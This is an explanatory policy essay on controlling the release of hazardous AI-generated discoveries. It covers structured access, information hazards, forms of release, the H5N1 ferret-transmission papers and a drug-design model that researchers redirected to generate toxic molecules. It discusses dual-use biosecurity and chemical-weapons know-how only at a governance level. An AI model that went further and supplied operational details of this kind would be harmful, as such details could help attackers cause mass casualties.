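# Controlling the release of discoveries made by AI systems

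## Controlling a discovery instead of the model that made it

AI systems now produce scientific results such as candidate drugs, protein and genome sequences, crystal structures, mathematical proofs, and attacks on ciphers. Most of these are harmless, but a few could help someone do serious damage, and whoever holds such a result has to decide who else may see it, when, and on what terms. This decision is separate from the more familiar one about who may use the AI. In this section, the *output* is the discovery and the *model* is the AI system that helped produce it. A company can keep a model private and publish everything it found, or sell access to the model and withhold one finding.

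Some outputs come from programs that do one job on request. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and a human scientist decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. Others come from *autonomous discovery systems*, which propose hypotheses, plan tests and interpret the results with little human direction, sometimes using a robotic laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces these systems back to Adam, a robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses based on the results. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two newer systems, Coscientist, which planned and carried out a chemical reaction, and Robin, which proposed a new medical use for an existing drug. King cautions that current systems still mostly work on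 questions and use instruments that people chose for them.

A more recent case shows how much the two decisions can differ. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how the company had two of its Claude models design small proteins that bind to 15 chosen target proteins, an early step in developing many drugs. Staff wrote one long prompt, and afterwards only approved requests such as network access and kept the machines running. The models chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran publicly available protein-design programs and ranked the candidates. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder.

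Anthropic published the prompts and all the data. In the same announcement, it kept protein design blocked for general users of its top model, Claude Fable 5, because it considers such skills *dual-use*, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. These decisions are consistent because a binder for a much-studied test protein is well understood, while someone able to design binders for any protein could make ones that are not.

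### Structured access to models

The vocabulary for controlling discoveries comes from a debate about AI models. In the early 2020s, people mostly discussed the release of models in terms of *publication norms*, which are conventions about when and how to publish AI research so as to gain the benefits and limit the harm. Bodies such as the Partnership on AI promoted these norms. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objected that this approach starts with the wrong question, because it treats a research result as information to be shared or withheld. A trained model is a file, but it is also a tool that people can use without having the file.

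*Structured access*, in Shevlane's sense, means letting people use a model without giving them a copy, usually over the internet, under conditions that someone sets and enforces. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model or building another like it. Use controls achieve little without modification controls, since anyone who has the model file can retrain it to remove the restrictions.

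OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. Approved users reached it through a web interface. OpenAI classed proposed uses as generally safe, forbidden or case-by-case, monitored traffic, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI had at first released only the smaller versions of its earlier model, GPT-2. Shevlane counts that as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because anyone who downloaded a copy could do anything with it. OpenAI now runs an access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) extends access to vetted developers and US government partners, and *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* (October) invites eligible academic laboratories to apply.

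Shevlane's case against relying on selective disclosure matters even more for outputs than it did for models. Selective disclosure works well enough for plain facts, such as medical records or a count of warheads, where one can release some and keep the rest. It works badly for know-how. Shevlane finds no safe point between knowing too little to use a technique at all and knowing enough to use it well, which is also enough to do harm with it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users were either stuck or found a substitute for the missing code online and then had a working chatbot. Whoever shares information also cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on.

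### Why outputs behave differently

Shevlane proposed letting people use a model while withholding the information behind it. This doesn't work for most outputs, because using them requires knowing them. A laboratory that wants to make a protein needs the sequence, and once it has the sequence, there is nothing left to withhold. A custodian could run tests on a withheld sequence and share only the results, but then nobody else could make anything from it. In 2020, DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold's predictions for proteins linked to Covid-19 without giving them the model. Shevlane cites this as a way of keeping a model out of users' hands, which it was, but the predictions themselves were released without restrictions.

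Every query to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can log it, refuse it, or later close the account if a new danger comes to light. Once an output is disclosed, the developer can't track how it is used. Readers can copy it, forward it, or keep it for years, and closing an account doesn't retrieve it. This is also true of outputs obtained properly under structured access. If OpenAI revoked a laboratory's use of GPT-Rosalind, the laboratory would still have every molecule it had found.

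A discovery can also be harder to control than the model that made it because it is much smaller. A leading model's files are huge and need expensive hardware to run, so stealing the model takes effort and using it takes money. The sequence of a small protein is perhaps a hundred letters long and fits easily on one page.

Then somebody else may find the same thing without any access to the original, which is *independent rediscovery*. Anthropic's models did their work with public design programs, and another group with a capable model could run the same programs. Secrecy does nothing to prevent this and may even help it along. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an *information hazard* as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", and distinguished several ways in which the harm can travel:

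- A data hazard lies in the specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in the general notion, which may be all that a well-prepared reader needs. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible makes it likelier that others will repeat it.
- An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a potent item from a mass of material that is already public.

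Withholding a sequence addresses the data hazard but not the other two. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it learns that the secret is worth having. So withholding an output mostly delays others from getting the result, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the result was to find. That difficulty is falling. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating one more hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of testing it in the physical world stays roughly the same.

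The continuing expense of testing makes outputs easier to control than models in one respect. Many outputs exist only *in silico*, on a computer, and do nothing until someone makes them. Nearly three quarters of Claude's protein designs failed to bind when laboratories made them, so a thief who had stolen the list beforehand would have had mostly designs that didn't work. Making things also involves other people. Companies that print DNA to order can check what a customer wants and who the customer is, a practice known as *synthesis screening*, and they can do this even after the text has leaked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this safeguard may not last, because desktop DNA printers could let people bypass the supplier and automated laboratories could replace the hands-on skill that the work used to require. Some outputs never had such a safeguard, such as a software attack that needs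 only an ordinary computer and works as soon as somebody types it in.

A single output is also easier to judge than the model that produced it. A toxicologist can assess one molecule, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. This advantage shrinks as the number of outputs grows, and models can already predict millions of crystal structures.

### Six forms of release

There is no established regime of structured access for outputs. Journals, companies, governments and security researchers developed separate practices for different problems, and no common rulebook or authority joins them. These practices take six forms, which differ considerably in what they let an outsider check. This matters in practice as well as in principle, because a finding that nobody can check may be wrong.

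*Full publication* releases the finding, the method and the data. An outsider can check all of it by rerunning the computation, ordering the same proteins and repeating the measurements. Anthropic's release of its binder data, which included the failures, came close to this.

Under *redaction*, the discoverer publishes the finding without the hazardous details. Readers can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the remaining data support it, but they cannot repeat the work. Shevlane's difficulty about know-how applies here. Removing only a few details protects little if a skilled reader can fill them in, as DialoGPT's users did, but removing many may leave honest researchers with nothing to build on.

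*Delay until a defence exists* means withholding the finding until a defence such as a vaccine or software patch is ready, then publishing it. Until then, outsiders can check at most that the discoverer has committed to a date or condition for publication; afterwards, they can inspect everything. This approach works only if somebody can build the defence and nobody hostile makes the same discovery before it is ready.

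With *tiered access*, the discoverer sorts the information by hazard and sets separate conditions for access to each level. Anyone might read a summary, for example, while only vetted researchers see the sequences. Microsoft's scheme for its data on redesigned toxins is the leading example. What people can check depends on their tier, so the public has to rely on the approved readers, who are at least not the discoverers. Tiered access is the form closest to Shevlane's idea, but it lacks the part that made the idea work for models, because an approved reader who has downloaded a file can pass it on.

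In *proof without disclosure*, one of the six methods, the discoverer gives outsiders mathematical evidence, which they can check, of having a result with some stated property, but reveals nothing that would let them use the result. Shevlane compares this to a sniffer dog that signals explosives in a bag without showing what else the bag contains. The method works far better for discoveries about ciphers than for discoveries about poisons, because a computer must be able to verify the claim. Google has used it for an attack that it did not publish.

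The last option is *secrecy*, under which outsiders can't check anything and may not know there is anything to check. A holder who announces that the secret exists gives them only an assurance they can't verify, and the announcement creates the idea hazard that Bostrom described.

People who cannot check a withheld finding might still be able to check the decision to withhold it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a procedure for this, written for AI safety research but plausibly usable in other fields. For each restriction, a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert fills in a form. The form covers who could misuse the material and how, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure the committee chose, and when it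 will review the decision. The members sign an entry in a public log, and the publication names them.

The purpose is to stop people from labelling anything awkward "hazardous". Such a log would show that named people had made a decision and when they planned to revisit it, but it would hardly show that they had decided well. In companies and research institutes, an internal safety team may replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary. This weakens the check where the temptation to hide things is strong, although claims in the higher tiers still need a named external reviewer.

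### Enforcing access through computing power

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but give their personal views, made a general case in September 2026 for restricting more than science has so far. Dual-use research is an old problem, and scientists have held back before, at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and in the dispute over bird-flu experiments that began in 2011. One of the main safeguards has been *tacit knowledge*, the unwritten laboratory skill that no paper conveys. An autonomous discovery system connected to an automated laboratory could supply that skill to people who lack it. It could also produce new knowledge quickly, and dangerous knowledge may be impossible to recall once it has spread. Tomašev and colleagues think openness may favour attackers over defenders for certain risks, including biological ones. They conclude that unconditional transparency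 may no longer be viable, and that publishing, peer review and data-sharing all need rethinking.

Their enforcement proposal relies on controlling access to computing power. People can copy algorithms and data at almost no cost, but autonomous discovery systems also need a great deal of computing power, which comes from physical machines that somebody owns. Researchers working on sensitive topics would therefore reach these systems only through monitored cloud services, after identity checks and with detailed audits of their activity. Anyone who showed dangerous intent would lose access immediately, and investigators could trace the activity to the people and institutions responsible.

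This applies Shevlane's structured access to the tools used to make a discovery. It governs who can make the discovery but leaves open what happens to the result. Anthropic's figures give some idea of how low a limit on computing would have to be. For each target in its single-target runs, Claude could use up to 2,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to run the design programs, which is about a hundred chips for a day. Many universities and companies could manage that, so a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary science. The argument from computing power is strongest for the model directing the work. As long as only a few firms can host a model that is capable enough, those firms are a natural place to check who is asking for what.

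Advocates of open access reply, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, that restriction concentrates power and that broad access may speed up the search for countermeasures. King emphasizes the first point most, warning of a "new scientific aristocracy" in which a few states, companies and universities control the systems capable of the most important discoveries. King also notes that excessive secrecy can obstruct public-health preparedness and independent safety research. King advocates "responsible openness", which would make scientific resources as accessible as possible while keeping proportionate controls for credible risks of serious harm, including controls on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures. Tomašev and colleagues warn that countries that treat discoveries as strategic assets will repeat each other's successes and failures. Secrecy can also spread for reasons unrelated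 to danger, since firms unable to patent what an AI invented may keep it as a trade secret.

Shevlane argued that giving everyone a technology lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that the main beneficiaries are often those who were already powerful. When handcuffs become widely available, for example, the power to arrest people does not spread with them. On this view, the way to share power over access is to bring governments or independent bodies into the decision. This argument has some force for models but less for outputs, because a small laboratory can use a model without seeing inside it but cannot use a sequence that is withheld from it.

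Whether wider disclosure helps produce countermeasures depends on who could build them. If a handful of firms maintain the software that needs fixing, telling those firms is enough, and telling everyone else mainly adds risk. But a treatment for a new pathogen might come from any of a thousand laboratories, so withholding the discovery from some of them reduces the chance of finding one.

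## The H5N1 flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Governments faced this problem in 2011, when two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The scientists did not use AI, but the dispute that followed tested whether a redacted paper could be combined with structured access. Journals were to print the general finding, and the US government was to pass the missing details privately to people who needed them, but the plan failed in a little over three months.

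H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly spreads between them, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for humans, so the results suggested that the virus might be able to cause a human pandemic.

### The board's two decisions

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced his team's result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts on research that could be misused, whether the journals should publish the papers. In 2005 the board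 had accepted the publication of two papers on the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

This time the members unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The NIH announced the advice on 20 December 2011, in an official statement collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In January 2012 the members wrote in *Science* that no one had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before, and that they judged the possible harm of full publication greater than the benefit. The advice was not binding, but the researchers accepted it under protest and the journals put off publication. On 20 January flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

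The Netherlands and the United States then asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to help. On 16 and 17 February it gathered 22 participants in Geneva, who read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redacting the papers was not viable, given how urgently health officials needed the information, and that full disclosure would be better for public health. Before disclosure, they wanted a safety and security review and a plan for explaining the work to the public.

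Not every participant joined this consensus. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious-disease institute, did not support full publication. Dutch ministers also pointed out, in a letter of 7 March, that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended. The letter is printed in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the bird flu papers of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

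The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the field, and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so neither would be of much immediate use to an attacker. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did, and that someone could soon misuse it. The majority had also come to see more value in the findings for tracking H5N1, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation.

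The US health secretary accepted the advice in April (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). The full papers appeared in *Nature* in May and in *Science* in June.

### The missing channel

The board reversed its position partly because of new evidence and partly because it had lost the option it preferred. In December the NIH had said that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), republished from the US radio network NPR, quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, a board member. He said officials told the members at the March meeting that "various legal and security impediments" made it impossible to share the details with some people and not others. That seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and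 publishing nothing.

The 12-to-6 vote is therefore a poor guide to the members' views on restricted access. The majority and the dissenters both saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people, and the board urged the government to build one quickly. In 2025, journals accepted such a scheme for a different kind of finding.

In 2012 nobody was in a position to run a channel that would give the full papers only to vetted readers. The NIH had paid for the research, but it could only make recommendations to the journals. The journals had the manuscripts but no means of vetting readers. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal would publish in full by default because no such mechanism existed. The WHO could convene a meeting, and participants there said that somebody would have to set the criteria for access, decide who met them, send the data securely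 and make sure that recipients kept it confidential. They thought that this would take international agreement on matters such as governance and liability, which nobody could reach in a few weeks.

They also doubted that the redacted details would stay secret. The recipients would have included laboratories and health agencies in many countries, and a leak from any of them could have made the redaction pointless. Even without a leak, knowledgeable scientists could probably work out the missing details, because the general techniques were familiar. Fouchier had also already told a conference that H5N1 could be made transmissible between mammals, so redaction came too late to prevent what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

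Export law was a further obstacle. US rules control the transfer of certain technical information as well as goods. Basic research is normally exempt, but Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, told NPR that researchers lose the exemption if they agree to limit access to their results for any reason. Both teams had agreed to do so at the US government's request.

Orr, writing from the US Commerce Department, explains in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* that passing controlled, unpublished information to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" even if both people are in the same American laboratory. The transfer then needs a licence, unless the foreign national has permanent residence or protected status. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation.

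This was cumbersome even for the NSABB's own March meeting. The US and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before the foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies. A permanent channel would have needed permission for far more readers, over years. The rules thus penalized the compromise that the government was trying to arrange, because a team needed an American licence to show its work to a few vetted colleagues abroad but not to publish everything.

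US free speech law also limited what officials could do. Fouchier told NPR that once he formally submitted the revised paper, *Science* would have a constitutional right to publish it. The government could ask an editor to hold something back, as it did in December, but such a request had no legal force.

Withholding the results from countries where H5N1 circulated could also have undermined the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the WHO's members had adopted in 2011. Under the framework, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) adds that a government that hides such methods from other governments may be suspected of developing biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids.

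### A manuscript as an export

The Dutch government had less experience with this sort of problem and no equivalent of the NSABB, and the American debate took its officials by surprise. According to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), they saw an export licence as the only instrument available.

The licence requirement came from an EU regulation on dual-use items. As Enemark explains, the regulation covers "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use listed goods. It treats emailing such information to someone outside the EU as an export. Highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses were on the list. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. No European government had previously applied the regulation to a scientific manuscript being submitted to a journal.

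In their March letter, the Dutch ministers said that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed a licence. They had already issued one, under strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the details at the WHO meeting. They were still considering four options: full publication, full details for a limited group, a reduced paper, or no publication.

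Fouchier believed his work was basic research and at first planned to send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. The demand for a licence came late, months after the NSABB had read an earlier version in the United States.

On 23 April thirty experts in health, science, security and non-proliferation met in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits, though the organizers did not ask them for a recommendation. Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April. The state secretary responsible, Bleker (2012), told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* that he had taken into account the NSABB's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. Although the Dutch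 government claimed a legal power to stop the paper, it relied partly on non-binding advice from a foreign committee.

Erasmus went to court anyway, and DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that the centre saw the case as a point of principle for scientific research. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that they should read the regulation's exemptions narrowly because preventing the spread of weapons was one of its priorities. In their view, Fouchier's findings were not already in the public domain, since the study went beyond known methods and *Science* had wanted to publish it as new. They also held that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves what counted as basic.

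The point about novelty would apply to almost any journal article, because journals rarely accept papers without new findings. The point about basic research is more debatable. Fouchier's lawyer argued that the team had made the virus only to understand how flu might adapt to mammals. But Fouchier had elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which made it sound more practical.

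An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in mid-2015 without settling either question. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage for a court to remedy, and the lower court should not have taken the case. In Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen said it was still not known whether the government had been entitled to demand the licence. To find out, a researcher would have to refuse to apply, or be turned down, and then go to court.

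It was also unclear where an export begins. Van der Bruggen thought that, formally, a paper in a Dutch journal should not need a licence, but an online paper reaches the rest of the world within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had dealt with this. The same doubt applies to emails and conference talks, and he thought it a bit ridiculous to seek a licence before speaking in Malta.

The government acted as though it had won the case. In October 2015, ministers told parliament that the ruling left the export-control system intact and that researchers must still check whether they need a licence before they publish (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*, 2015). The government had also rejected the Dutch academy of sciences' proposal for a permanent, independent board to advise researchers on such risks.

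Enemark objects that the regulation gave officials only two choices, to refuse a licence or to allow full publication. He proposes a third, a permit for "targeted export". An applicant would name the recipients, and the government would license the applicant to send the complete findings only to them. A letter from a journal could confirm that reviewers were satisfied with the science. The government would then send the findings, with the list of recipients, to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention.

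That last step addresses the charge of secrecy, but it would also give the findings to any member state with a hidden weapons programme. The rest of the idea looks more workable, since the licence for the WHO meeting had already allowed a limited group to read the findings under conditions. Dutch officials seem to have had enough legal flexibility to allow a single meeting, but they had no organization to choose readers and supervise them for years afterwards.

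### Whether the papers were worth publishing

Fouchier's main argument for publication was that health officials could stop a dangerous outbreak before it spread if they knew what to look for, and that laboratories could test vaccines and drugs in advance. The six dissenters on the NSABB argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain in time. Keim added that the available vaccines and drugs were not good enough to stop a pandemic even if someone spotted it early.

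This disagreement has continued since the papers were published. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) covers *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Supporters of the research say its findings help experts judge which circulating strains are dangerous and which vaccines to stockpile. Critics say it has not produced medical countermeasures and that safer methods could work as well. When the report appeared in March 2025, H5N1 still did not spread easily between people, so Fouchier's early warning had not been tested against a strain that did.

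Opponents of publication feared above all that someone would use the paper as a recipe. Fouchier replied that terrorists had much easier options, and that other scientists had already published methods for making similar viruses. The second reply is weaker than it sounds because, as Enemark points out, a paper collects and explains scattered information, so attackers as well as honest researchers need less time and skill. Enemark also mentions a better reason for doubting the danger: people's ability to use technical knowledge depends strongly on organization and management, which a paper can't pass on.

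No one has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper. This is only weak evidence that the risk was small, because the board feared a rare catastrophe, and fourteen years without one would be unsurprising even if the danger was real.

There is more evidence for the worry about accidents. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of a scientist somewhere accidentally catching a virus was nearly 20% over ten years. Publication could add to this risk by helping less careful laboratories repeat the work. Fouchier answered that research had never triggered a virus pandemic. In 2014, however, US federal laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax, found forgotten samples of live smallpox, and sent out a dangerous flu strain. These incidents were unrelated to the H5N1 papers, but they gave reason to doubt laboratory safety. That October, the White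 House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The risk of accidents is mainly a reason to limit who does such experiments. Redaction reduces that risk only to the extent that it stops others from repeating them.

Some of the urgency also looks overstated in hindsight. Participants at the WHO meeting had rejected redaction because health officials needed the information quickly. But the research pause, planned for 60 days, lasted until January 2013, and no H5N1 pandemic occurred before then. Governments could probably have used those months to build a channel for sharing the details with health officials, although nobody in February 2012 could have counted on having that long.

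By March 2012 the NSABB itself thought that reviewers should look for such dangers early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. Later US policy put more of the scrutiny at the funding stage. The dispute over NIH-funded bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is an example of this change. The researchers published their results in 2016, and the argument since then has been about whether the funding pause should have covered the experiments. Early review has a weakness, though, because researchers may not foresee their results. Fouchier had sought his grant four or five years before the Malta conference, and van der Bruggen recalls that the team was surprised when the experiment worked.

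## The toxic molecules generated by a drug-design model

Early review also depends on somebody noticing that a project could be dangerous. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, had never considered that its work could be dangerous. Then Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to speak at a conference about how such AI could be misused. While preparing the talk, the company's scientists changed their drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

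Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the result in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a commentary published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Ekins, who owns and runs the company, later used a set of slides with the same title to explain how the commentary came to be published.

In less than six hours, on one of the company's servers, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included many known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than the publicly known agents. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run wasn't any different from the company's usual work.

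Some retellings exaggerated the result. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast interview, described thousands of new biochemical weapons in its introduction. The company had only a list of structures with predicted scores, and some of them were decades old.

### What the company held back

The commentary gave the running time, the number of molecules and the general idea. It withheld the details of the approach, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Its chart plotted the new molecules without identifying them. In the terms used earlier, the authors redacted the method and kept the molecules secret. Ordinary readers can't check the figure of 40,000 or judge how many of the new molecules were plausible, so they have to trust the authors and a few reviewers.

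The authors did consult others. According to Ekins, Spiez reviewed and approved the text before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut further details from a draft that the authors had already censored, and publication took five months. Despite these precautions, the journal released the commentary by accident, before telling the authors. It stayed free to read for a month, according to the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), from the proceedings of a workshop on publishing computational biology.

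These checks mostly concerned how much detail to print. Spiez had asked for the talk, so it was hardly a neutral judge of whether the work should become public. Ekins told the workshop that he had no training in dual-use research, had not weighed the benefits against the risks, and had no plan for limiting the harm. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. The H5N1 researchers, by contrast, had a government funder that could put their manuscripts before a board.

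This kind of secrecy lasts only as long as the discoverer maintains it. After the commentary appeared, people contacted Ekins wanting to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons. He refused, but the company still knew how to repeat the run, so the secret depended on the judgement of a few employees who had not expected that responsibility.

In 2022 Ekins also heard from White House science and security staff, took a phone call from the FBI, and gave a talk to the Australia Group, an informal association of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them, invited him to a workshop it was holding with a chemistry union.

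Ekins later told the National Academies workshop that he would probably not have published the work had he foreseen the consequences. In his slides, he wrote that publication made people take the problem more seriously, but questioned whether the work should have been published at all. He also wondered whether others might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

In 2023 the same four authors published recommendations for preventing such misuse, including waiting lists for powerful models, access through a hosted service, and more ethics training. They also wanted researchers to disclose in their papers when a method could be misused. This last recommendation is somewhat at odds with Ekins's regret, although researchers can mention a danger without demonstrating it.

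### New molecules and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals based on their intended purpose, but its inspections rely largely on three lists, called *schedules*, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Member states must declare certain activities involving these chemicals and accept inspections.

The ban itself rests on the *general-purpose criterion*. The OPCW explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears in the schedules. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* gives the example of chlorine gas, which is not in the schedules but is still banned as a weapon under the treaty.

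The schedules can cover a molecule that nobody has made before. Some entries in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* define a whole family of chemicals and name a few familiar members only as examples. Anyone who makes a newly designed molecule that belongs to one of these families must follow the existing rules. The rules don't cover a similar molecule that falls just outside the definition, however toxic it is.

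But the schedules require nothing while the molecule exists only as a file. A company with 40,000 structures on a server has no quantity to declare and no production line to inspect, even if some are structures of scheduled agents.

The general-purpose criterion covers molecules outside every listed family, but it depends on intent. The treaty forbids states to develop chemical weapons or help anyone else do so, and requires them to extend these bans to people through criminal law. Designing a molecule on a computer could therefore be a first step in developing a weapon if the designer meant to make it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did the work to warn people, and the treaty allows research for peaceful and protective purposes. If Ekins had knowingly helped the people who wanted weapons, he would probably have broken the law.

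A file of toxic molecules is little evidence of what its owner intends to do with it. Drug companies have good reason to predict which molecules are toxic so they can avoid them, and their records could look much like an attacker's. Investigators would need other evidence, such as messages or purchases, and by the time they found it, a physical weapon might already exist.

The treaty's schedules and criterion give no guidance on whether to publish a new structure. Publishing one as a warning does not count as developing a weapon, so the authors and the journal decide. The treaty also has no procedure for restricting such a structure to vetted researchers, which Microsoft's tiered scheme later provided for its toxin data. Export controls, including those for materials, also rely heavily on lists.

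### How much the molecules would help an attacker

Some critics thought the alarm was overdone. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of them. An attacker who only wants something lethal doesn't need a new molecule, and most known agents have already been shown to work.

A new molecule would mainly appeal to someone trying to get around controls. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of an outside expert group, warns that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Ghionis's *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (2025) also asks whether AI might open routes around existing controls. It was a statement to the treaty's annual conference for the Harvard Sussex Program, a research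 group on these weapons. Von Csefalvay's objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI makes chemical weapons deadlier, but it doesn't address the worry about inspections.

The commentary doesn't establish whether the new molecules were as toxic as the software predicted, because its evidence was entirely computational. The model's output included real warfare agents, which suggests that it was searching in a dangerous area, but this doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be toxic in practice.

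At the National Academies workshop, Roger Brent, of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, pointed out that a design tool can be useful without being completely accurate. Lynda Stuart, of the Fund for Science and Technology, agreed, and said that being able to filter candidates matters more than being able to design them, because a good filter saves laboratory work. They were discussing biology, but the point also applies to toxic molecules. Generating 40,000 candidates took an afternoon, but nobody outside the company and the review process can say how well the model's scores separated real poisons from false alarms.

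Somebody would then have to make the chemical. The OPCW group says this has historically been hard because it takes tacit knowledge as well as ingredients, equipment and suppliers. AI tools can now help plan how to make a molecule, which removes some of the difficulty. Some vendors offer these tools with little or no check on who is using them.

The group also discusses *cloud laboratories*, companies that use their own automated equipment to run experiments customers specify over the internet. It cites a RAND study that identified 15 such organizations. A customer who combined a cloud laboratory with planning software could, in principle, have a complex molecule made without handling any of the ingredients. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases might then see only part of what was happening.

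The difficulty of making a chemical is still the best reason to doubt that a list like this one would quickly lead to an attack, but it is a weaker reason now than it was in 2022. That difficulty also depends increasingly on companies that can refuse orders, such as cloud laboratories. These laboratories can ask customers who they are and what they want to make, much as DNA suppliers do, and the group recommends that the OPCW encourage this.

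### Whether the warning spread the idea

The commentary is a clear example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It described a possibility that few people had considered and attached a memorable number to it, and newspapers and broadcasters in several countries repeated the story. Removing technical details did not prevent this. The best evidence that the publicity did some harm is that people approached Ekins for help with weapons, though he has not suggested that any of them succeeded.

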